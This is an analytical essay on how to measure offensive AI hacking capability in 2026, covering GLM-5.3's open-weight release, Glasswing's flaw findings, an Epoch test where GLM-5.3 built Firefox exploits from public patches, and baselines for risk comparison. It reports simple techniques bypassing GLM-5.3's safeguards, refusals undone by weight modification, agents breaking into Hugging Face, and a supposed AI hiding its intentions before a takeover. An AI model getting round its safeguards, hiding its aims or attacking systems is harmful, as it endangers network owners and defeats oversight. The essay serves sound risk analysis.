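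Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. On the same day it opened a website listing more than 2,400 security flaws that it said its GLM models had found, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offered to scan open-source projects for maintainers who asked. It admitted that once the weights were public it couldn't control how people changed or used the model.

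Three days later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably accelerate the threat considerably, and linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement. OpenAI sells a competing product, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for dropping the requirement, whereas Z.ai's restrictions were temporary from the start.

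The delay added 14 days, or roughly 11%, to a window that would otherwise have lasted about 129 days. Firefox users in Anthropic's study typically waited longer than that, 19 days, for a single fix. Partners who found a serious flaw on the first day and took the usual two weeks to repair it would have finished around the day the weights were due to be released, with no time left to get the repair to users.

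It also did little for the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is unsurprising, because people who could modify the weights could soon have undone two weeks of work on refusals.

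A longer delay, or one timed to suit a particular group of defenders, might have achieved more. For example, Z.ai could have shared its exploit results with browser makers and waited for them to ship fixes. Neither Axios nor KrASIA mentions any such condition.

### What defenders fixed during the window

Mozilla provides the clearest evidence that defenders gained from early access. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has used closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI to look for flaws in Firefox since February 2026, and has since shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. It believes early access exposed many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

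Volunteers and small teams maintain much open-source software, and they have had a harder time. A month into Glasswing, Anthropic reported that it had used Mythos Preview over the previous few months to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found about 6,200 flaws it thought were serious. Security firms checked 1,752 of them and confirmed about 90% as real and 62% as serious. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

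By 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings, but its public ledger listed only 7,349. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a breakdown of the ledger by VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. Of the entries, 1,654 were duplicates, Anthropic had withdrawn 419, and 193 were waiting to be reported to maintainers. Maintainers had fixed 217 of the flaws reported to them and had not yet fixed the other 4,866. The share of reported flaws that were fixed had dropped from about 14% after one month to about 4%, although the early figure covers only serious flaws and the later one may not.

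Finding flaws had become much faster than checking and repairing them. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and it began sending unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. He analysed 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. In the subtraction above, the closed model shortens only the first term, and the rest depends on people who already have too much to do.

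VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also counts 442 CVEs (public catalogue entries for known flaws) credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Perhaps the fixes arrived first, or few attackers would have been interested in these flaws anyway.

The count leaves out a lot of work. The German news site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products quietly. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) note in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that companies don't have to request CVEs for flaws they find themselves. They add that Mozilla recently began publishing a separate advisory for each memory bug instead of grouping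 them, which raises its count without any change in the software.

The ledger may also be slow to record repairs. It added only 15 fixes between early September and early November, and at that rate maintainers would need over 50 years to resolve the existing reports. Even so, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported were probably still unfixed when GLM-5.3's weights were released.

### GLM-5.3 against Firefox

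Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 once it was available. The set-up in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) was meant to resemble an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The model received a Firefox release, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the day of that release. Mozilla puts security fixes into its public source code before the corresponding release and describes them as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise which changes were security fixes. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model was told to look for fixes that hadn't reached users yet and then worked without help.

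GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor having to click anything. An attacker could steal saved passwords or login cookies this way. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours per release, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

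The cost of about $1,000 per release covers only the final attack. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would need to repeat only some of that work. For the most recent versions, the model also had to combine the vulnerability it had worked out from the fix with a second, unpublished one. Mozilla fixed that second flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder.

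Epoch spent about as much on Google Chrome and never succeeded. Ament and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from that failure, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence.

Mozilla had already done much of what a careful defender could do. By June it was releasing its smaller updates roughly weekly, and in September it sped up its main release cycle. If each fix shipped in the next weekly update, the average wait would be three and a half days, and an attacker who needed 12 hours would still have three days left. The actual wait is probably longer, because browser updates need several days of testing before they reach everyone.

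Taking over a browser usually requires one flaw to run code inside the process that displays a page and another to escape the sandbox. Mozilla now plans to publish fixes for the two layers at different times, so that a patch reveals only one of the flaws an attacker needs. It has also gone back to keeping the tests for fixed bugs secret until users have the update. Staggering the fixes would make the attack harder, but its protection is limited, because in Epoch's runs GLM-5.3 found one of the flaws it needed without any published fix.

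Defenders' work during the window can therefore help attackers after it closes. Antipov reports that Mozilla has found signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some fixes for bugs that stronger models found. A flaw that GLM-5.3 couldn't have found on its own becomes easier to exploit once a closed model finds it and Mozilla publishes the fix. The fix protects people who update promptly but leaves everyone else worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

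Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one, and it combined them into a working exploit. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of the model's time and $20.40. The risk is larger for software that people update less often than a browser. Industrial control systems and medical devices often run for months between maintenance periods, and Xiao and colleagues expect them to become even more exposed as exploits get cheaper.

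### The October 2026 disclosures and attacks

In late October 2026, people began calling a sudden run of critical vulnerability disclosures "Black October". The disclosures included one nicknamed PHP2Shell and another in GitLab. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an accompanying rise in reported hacks and news of a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Wall Street Journal reported that incident responders were under strain.

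Much of this increase could come from defenders' work. A disclosure means somebody has found a flaw, and often that a fix exists, so disclosures should surge when thousands of researchers get better tools. Counts can also rise because of bookkeeping, as the change in Mozilla's advisories shows. Only about 0.5% of the year's CVEs credit Anthropic, so Glasswing can't account for much of the rise in CVEs, but many other people use AI to search for flaws.

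Lambert thinks the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise with this wave of attacks, but he doesn't trace any of them to an open-weight model. The dates don't settle whether the attackers used one either. The attacks began about two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, long enough for criminals to have built something with them. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within a week of those weights, and security researchers were using closed models throughout.

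The closest thing to a documented case came in August, before the weights were released. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Such agents can often run on either an open-weight or a closed model, so the finding doesn't establish which kind the attacker used.

Evidence that criminals are interested in open-weight models is stronger than evidence that they have done harm with them. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. But he also said that much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks wasn't very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use the models at scale. The absence of traced attacks isn't very reassuring, though, because developers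 have no logs to search when criminals run a model on their own servers.

### Lambert's claim about an open-weight Mythos

Shortly before the October wave, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought existing trends would accelerate rather than the risk suddenly changing. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same ability threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have happened.

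Lambert was responding to warnings that he thought had exaggerated the danger and influenced the US government. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. Lambert found the writer Zvi Mowshowitz more reasonable, though Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos" from attackers with exploits for nearly all software.

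After the October wave, Lambert still largely stood by the argument, but he was nervous about it and noted that he isn't a security expert. He conceded that "fine" undersells what is coming for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period, and that he should have given more credit to people who had predicted instability but not collapse. He thought the chaos had so far affected companies that run large digital products but not public infrastructure. He also used Epoch's Firefox result to argue that an exploit is only one step in an attack, because a hacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

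Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* defends a similar position on different grounds. It argues that a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people would have to act before they saw evidence. Criminals using open-weight models would cause visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, and society could respond as it happened. This argument depends on the early attacks being survivable, so it is more convincing for data theft than for attacks on hospitals or power grids.

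Saxe makes the opposite case in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that no single task holds back most cybercrime, so the ability to write difficult exploits isn't what matters most. He says a privately run model can help with many stages of an attack, and an operator could supervise a team of agents that break in, stay hidden and spread through a victim's network. He thinks GLM-5.2 was already good enough for this in June, so a window measured from Mythos Preview's release starts from the wrong model. Baker's remarks about criminals' limited skill are some evidence that the emergency hadn't arrived by then.

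A more basic problem with using GLM-5.3 to judge what an open-weight Mythos would have done is that GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months working with Mythos Preview. Releasing Mythos as an open-weight model in April would have removed that time. If Mozilla's account is right, attackers could have searched for Firefox's flaws with the same model while Mozilla was still fixing them. Lambert's claim holds up better for open-source projects, because maintainers had fixed so few of the reported flaws by November that an April release might not have left them much worse off than GLM-5.3's release in August did.

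## Which baseline suits which comparison

An analyst can set the offensive baseline at the closed frontier, at the best open-weight model, or at a different level for each kind of attacker. The analyst can also report both the closed and open-weight scores, along with the lag between them. Supporters of these four options disagree partly because they have different dates and attackers in mind.

### The closed frontier as a forecast

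The best argument for tracking the closed frontier is that it shows what other people will have later. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace this to the falling cost of training. They treat a model's performance as a function of what its developer spends on computing power for training. The same spending buys better performance every year because chips get cheaper and training methods need less computation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

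Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which any given level of performance gets cheaper and more people can afford it, and a performance effect, in which any given budget buys a better model. The performance effect keeps the largest developers ahead while smaller ones reach levels the largest have already passed. Dangerous skills therefore tend to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, then in those of companies with moderate budgets, and finally in models that individuals can train. The biggest spenders' lead grows if they raise their budgets faster than everyone else, and shrinks when performance nears a ceiling, as happened years ago with handwritten digit recognition.

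The basic version of this argument assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Once a company publishes a model's weights, individuals can use it without waiting until they can afford to train one. The delay that matters to a network owner is therefore the time until some company can match the closed frontier and chooses to publish its weights.

Anthropic made a similar argument when it announced Project Glasswing, predicting that such abilities would soon spread, a warning that Lambert criticises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the strongest current models, and its stated purpose is also to help governments prepare. The closed model's score may already be close to the actual capability of a state with strong AI companies of its own.

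One objection is that very few people can use the ability that closed scores measure today. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the closed scores in the July 2026 comparison don't describe the models as companies ordinarily serve them. A firm that prepares for the closed score might spend its budget on attacks that hardly anyone can carry out and neglect the ones it faces every week.

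That is a good reason not to treat the closed model's score as a measure of today's threat, but it matters less for slow projects. If a defence takes a year to build, attackers will use next year's models against it, and today's closed frontier is probably a better guide to those than today's open-weight models.

### The best open-weight model as today's threat

In *Open weight models make the Mythos debate moot*, the security journalists Wilson and Uren take the opposite view. Discussing a warning from the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI is accelerating cyber threats, they argue that nobody can any longer restrict AI's offensive hacking skills to well-meaning people, whatever export controls apply to frontier models. Uren made the same argument that week in his newsletter, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

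The case for the open-weight baseline is that anyone can run an open-weight model cheaply, without supervision and for as long as they like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers may also be able to use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones. This would be much harder to do on the closed models themselves, because their developers control and monitor access. A better open-weight model may therefore make closed models easier to break into.

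The open-weight baseline goes out of date quickly. Anyone who set their defences by GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would have had to revise them for Kimi K3 in July and again for GLM-5.3 in August. "Moot" was an exaggeration in June, since GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits.

Updating the open-weight figure often works for decisions that an organisation can change within days, such as how many people watch for intruders at night or how quickly staff must install patches. It doesn't help someone choosing the design of a network that will stay in use for five years. Published open-weight scores are also lower bounds, so even an up-to-date figure needs some allowance for what a capable attacker could add.

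### A baseline for each attacker

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask analysts to first name the likely attackers and their resources, since an individual hacker and a state agency use different methods. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies the same idea to developers deciding whether to publish a model. It also treats access as a spectrum, from fully closed services through gated releases to unrestricted downloads, which suits the approach because attackers also differ in how much access they can get.

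Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this into a formal model. A group that can't use a restricted model gets an adequate substitute at some random time, and its chance of doing so is the same in every month. If the yearly rate is λ, the probability that the group has a substitute after t years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

The rate adds up every route the group has to a substitute, such as building its own model, stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through a middleman, or waiting for a foreign company to publish something similar. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 a year, so they take about 1.05 years on average. At that rate, 38% of them would have a substitute after six months and 61% after a year. Opportunistic attackers have few of these routes, so their rate may be close to zero.

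A ministry that expects a sophisticated attacker six months after a closed model appears should plan for a 38% chance that the attacker performs at about the closed score. It should not plan for the average of the open and closed scores, because no actual attacker performs at that average. A shop that attracts only opportunistic attackers can use the open score.

Nobody knows the rates. Commey assumes values for them, and his results depend heavily on those values. He compared four release policies at 2,048 combinations of inputs. Keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 7.7% of the combinations when the inputs varied over narrow ranges, and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones. Defenders also rarely know who will attack them. A hospital might face a ransomware gang one year and a foreign intelligence service the next.

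Rough classes of attacker may be good enough, though. An organisation can ask who is the most capable attacker with a reason to target it, and how much closed-model capability that attacker could plausibly get. The choice of baseline then depends on judgments about attackers, which security teams have some practice making, rather than on arguments about models.

### Both scores and the lag

AISI's July study gives open-weight scores, closed scores and the number of months between them. *Sovereign by necessity?* also compares open-weight and closed results, and describes the remaining gap as real but narrowing. The open-weight scores show what anyone can do now, the closed scores show what the strongest models can do, and the lag suggests when open-weight models will catch up.

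Three numbers can also give readers three chances to pick the one they like, and none of them is a decision. But the lag provides a way to choose between the scores. Suppose a defence takes T months to put in place and the lag is L months. When the defence is ready, the open frontier will be where the closed frontier was L months before that date, or T − L months from now. With AISI's lag of four to seven months, this gives different baselines for different projects:

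| Project | Time to complete (T) | Where open-weight models will be by then |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patch | Days | About today's open-weight score |
| Network overhaul | 6 months | About today's closed score, give or take a month or two |
| Replacement of an industrial control system | 24 months | Where closed models will be in 17 to 20 months |

Both of today's scores are too low a baseline for the control system, so its owner needs a forecast of the closed frontier. Any defence that has to last also needs a forecast. A network that takes six months to overhaul and stays in service for four years will face much stronger open-weight models than those available on its first day.

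The rule assumes a constant lag, which is a weak assumption in 2026 because open-weight developers may need longer than usual to match an unusually large jump such as Mythos Preview's.

### When the lag changes the trend

Many comparisons ask whether attackers' abilities grow faster than protection spreads. For these, the choice of baseline may not matter at all. To see when it does, let C(t) be the closed frontier at time t, on a scale where steady progress is a straight line. The number of doublings in task length is such a scale. If open-weight models trail by L(t) months, the open frontier is:

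O(t) = C(t − L(t))

Differentiating gives its growth:

dO/dt = C′(t − L) × (1 − dL/dt)

If the closed frontier grows at a steady rate g and the open frontier trails it by a time lag L, the open frontier grows at g × (1 − dL/dt). When the lag is constant, both frontiers grow at g, and the open line runs parallel to the closed one, lower by g × L. An analyst who only wants to know whether offense or defense is improving faster therefore gets the same answer from either baseline.

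When the lag shrinks, open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones. The midpoint of AISI's estimates of the lag fell from 8 months for 2025 models to 5.5 months for mid-2026 models. If this took a year, the lag shrank by about 0.21 months per month, and open-weight models were improving about 21% faster than closed ones. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that closed models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At a rate 21% faster, open-weight models would have doubled theirs about every 3.9 months.

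The choice of baseline affects whether defence appears to be gaining or losing ground only if defence improves at a rate between those of closed and open-weight models. For example, if defenders doubled the length of attack they can stop every 4.3 months, they would be gaining on closed models but losing ground to open-weight ones. The open-weight baseline would then make the present look less alarming but the trend more alarming.

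The 21% is very uncertain, because AISI's estimates are ranges. If the lag fell from 10 months to 4 within a year, open-weight models were improving 50% faster than closed ones, but if it rose from 6 months to 7, they were improving 8% more slowly. Mozilla's trend lines imply that open-weight models were improving 41% faster, compared with 21% from AISI's midpoints.

A constant lag in time can mean a large difference in capability. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of L months means that closed models can complete tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long as open-weight models can. That is about 1.8 times for a four-month lag and 2.8 times for a seven-month lag. At those lags, if the best closed model can reliably handle hacking tasks that take an expert an hour, the best open-weight model can reliably handle tasks that take an expert about 21 to 33 minutes.

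The factor depends on the doubling time, which AISI had estimated at 8 months as recently as November 2025. With that doubling time, the same lags give factors of only 1.4 to 1.8. The 4.7-month estimate leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which did much better than the trend predicted. AISI couldn't measure by how much, because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks even with a tight token limit. If open-weight models are 11 to 14 months behind Mythos Preview, as its jump on Epoch AI's cyber index suggests, the factor rises to about five to eight with a 4.7-month doubling time.

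### A ledger for July 2026

When an analyst compares levels, the choice of baseline matters only if the defence falls between the scores of the closed frontier model and the best open-weight model. For example, the joint test that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July used a 32-step range. Suppose a company's defences have a strength of 20 on that range, meaning they stop any attacker whose model would not reach step 20.

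| Model, as of 23 July 2026 | Average step reached | Does the defence hold? |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, already downloadable | 11 | Yes |
| Kimi K3, weights due by 27 July | 17 | Yes, on average |
| Leading closed models, system-level safeguards off | 28.5 | No |
| Leading closed models as the public gets them | No figure | Unknown |

The defence holds against the open-weight baseline and fails against the closed one. The same would be true of any defence with a strength between 17 and 28.5. A defence of strength 15 would fail against both baselines and one of strength 30 would hold against both, so the company wouldn't need to decide which baseline to use.

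Averages make the defence look safer than it is. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, so the other nine averaged only about 15. The company would stop K3 most of the time but occasionally lose badly. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Anyone who can't tolerate a single break-in should judge the defence by the best run instead of the average, and by that measure the defence had already failed against an open-weight model in July.

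The results behind the closed row vary similarly, since even the best closed models didn't finish every run. By then, four publicly available closed models had completed the range at least once, though in tests without their outer safeguards.

If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, as AISI estimates, one of them would reach the July closed score by late February 2027, and perhaps by late November 2026. An open-weight model would pass step 20 earlier than that. The defence would therefore be useful against attackers with open-weight models for a few months, and probably less.

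By the end of August, Z.ai had reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which was higher than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. If Z.ai's figures are right, an open-weight model led the models compared on that test, so there was no open-weight lag. GLM-5.3 still trailed both models on ExploitBench.

### The models that defenders can use

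A comparison also needs a baseline for defenders, who don't all have the same models. Glasswing's partners can use Anthropic's strongest models. Most other organisations have either the public versions of closed models, whose safeguards also block some defensive work, or an open-weight model they run themselves.

| Attackers' model | Defenders' model | Example | Who has the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
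| Open-weight | Restricted closed | Ransomware gang against a browser maker in Glasswing | Defender, by about the lag |
| Open-weight | Open-weight | Ransomware gang against a hospital that runs its own model | Neither |
| Near the closed frontier | Restricted closed | State agency against the browser maker | Neither, or only slightly |
| Near the closed frontier | Open-weight | State agency against the hospital | Attacker, by about the lag |

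Analysts can easily compare the wrong attackers and defenders. If they assume that attackers use closed models and hospitals use open-weight ones, they will find attackers ahead, but that result applies to a state attacking a hospital and is of little use for assessing ransomware. Comparing attackers who use open-weight models with Glasswing's partners will show defenders ahead, which is true of very few organisations.

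Open-weight models can do a good deal of defensive work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that their most credible role is in parts of a larger process, such as sorting through suspected flaws, drafting patches, writing tests that catch a returning bug, and analysing private code that a company can't send to an outside service. A cheap model can make this work more expensive if it produces more suspected flaws but a smaller share of them are real, because the company may then spend more on checking reports than it saves on the model. The relevant measure is the cost of the whole process at a given quality, which a comparison of model scores can't show.

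Companies are also publishing open-weight models made for defence. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released Antares, a family of models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Lambert describes open models in general as providing balance.

The outcome also depends on more than which side has the better model. Defenders know their own systems and can see their own logs, which helps them even when both sides have the same model. Pilz and colleagues expect a defender's lead to be most useful against individuals, who trail furthest behind, and less useful against authoritarian states and well-funded companies. Even near a performance ceiling, a large developer could run many more copies of its model than an attacker. In biology, a lead may help much less. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a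 somewhat weaker one.

Restricting a model can put defenders behind, because whenever attackers find substitutes faster, they have the ability for longer than defenders do. Commey assumes that small, scattered defenders find substitutes at a rate of 0.70 a year, more slowly than sophisticated attackers. After a year, 61% of the attackers would have an equivalent model, but only 50% of the defenders would.

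Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they can use it in time. Commey calculates the chance that a defender finishes deploying protection before attackers get a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would barely improve those odds.

### Marginal risk and the decision to publish

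A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to consider its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing technology already allows. The developer therefore uses the best existing open-weight model as the baseline to subtract, rather than as the estimate of what attackers can do. Kapoor and colleagues measure marginal risk against both closed models and older technology such as web search.

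The choice of baseline makes a large difference on Moonshot's exploit test. Kimi K3.1 Pro adds nothing over DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which had scored higher, but it adds 48 points over Moonshot's own Kimi K3. With either baseline, an attacker who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a model that can solve four-fifths of the tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues ask for more than a subtraction of scores. Their framework has six steps:

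1. Identify the threat and the people behind it.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They reviewed seven studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly covered some of these steps. In early 2024 they applied the framework and judged the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which downloadable models had already made much easier to produce.

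The low estimate for vulnerability detection depended on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. That assumption fits Glasswing's partners much better than volunteer maintainers with thousands of unfixed reports. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that closed release isn't automatically safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

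Marginal risk can differ between groups. In Commey's model, publishing a restricted AI model after a year would give it to the 39% of sophisticated attackers and the 50% of defenders who still lacked an equivalent, so it would help defenders more if both groups found it equally useful. But it would also give the AI model to nearly all opportunistic attackers. When attackers are slower than defenders to get an equivalent, release helps attackers more, and in one of his examples it adds almost four times as much to attackers as to defenders.

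If a state already has an equivalent model, keeping the weights private doesn't reduce what the state can do. However dangerous that state is, it therefore doesn't affect the developer's decision about whether to release them. The developer still has to weigh the benefit to defenders and other users against misuse by opportunists and the fact that nobody can undo a release.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk isn't a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't account for the model's benefits or for what society loses if the developer withholds it, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

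The more serious objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose developers treat a gain of five points over the best open-weight model as negligible, and the best model scores 33% on an exploit test. After ten such releases, the score would be 83%, though no developer would have added more than five points. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this the "boiling frog" effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" for the same reason.

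A fixed comparison, like OpenAI's between gpt-oss and o3, would expose the gradual buildup of risk across open-weight releases, but it would eventually count against a model that gives attackers nothing they can't already download. Developers could use both, judging ordinary releases by marginal risk and setting an absolute limit that no release may exceed. The limit would stop the buildup as long as every leading open-weight developer kept to it. Once one of them published a model above it, the others would gain little safety by staying below.

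### Safety frameworks that refer to competitors

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them compared risk with competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

| Developer | What its framework allowed or considered, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protection |
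| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Could adjust security levels if its model was no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft | Considered the uplift a model gives beyond other tools, including open-weight models |
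| Amazon | Considered the uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

In these clauses, Anthropic and OpenAI described how they would respond to a competitor's behaviour, while Microsoft and Amazon only said what they would compare their models with. Anthropic said it would then push for US regulation to reduce the overall risk. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any change publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Some of these texts have since changed, and Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026.

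In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still allowed the company, when one of its models reached a dangerous level of capability for misuse, to consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. The rationale is that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The framework also allowed Google to publish a model's weights if the company judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

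This makes some sense, because strict safeguards on a closed model cost money and annoy legitimate users, and they achieve little if an attacker can download an equally good model without them. The argument is stronger for protection against theft, because nobody needs to steal a model that is no better than a free one. Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow companies to consider open models when they decide on security, but is less clear on whether they may do so for other safeguards.

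A developer would have to establish that the other model is as capable as its own and has weaker protections, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. Companies have trouble measuring even their own models. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Public scores for a rival's model may also be exaggerated, and some of its protections may be invisible from outside. Open-weight models are easier to check, since anyone can download and test them.

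Even an accurate comparison can mislead, because some risks grow with the number of users. A model that gives bad advice to people in a mental health crisis does more harm if a hundred million people use it than if a million do, whatever its competitors offer. An additional model can also add risk without being stronger than the existing ones, because two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. For example, V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 could do more hacking together than separately.

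These clauses also connect the two baselines, because a strong open-weight release could lead closed developers to relax their safeguards. Attackers would then gain the new model and also get more out of the closed ones. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which released the leading open-weight models in 2026, weren't among the thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025. American companies had therefore made some of their own safeguards depend on the decisions of developers that had made no such commitments.
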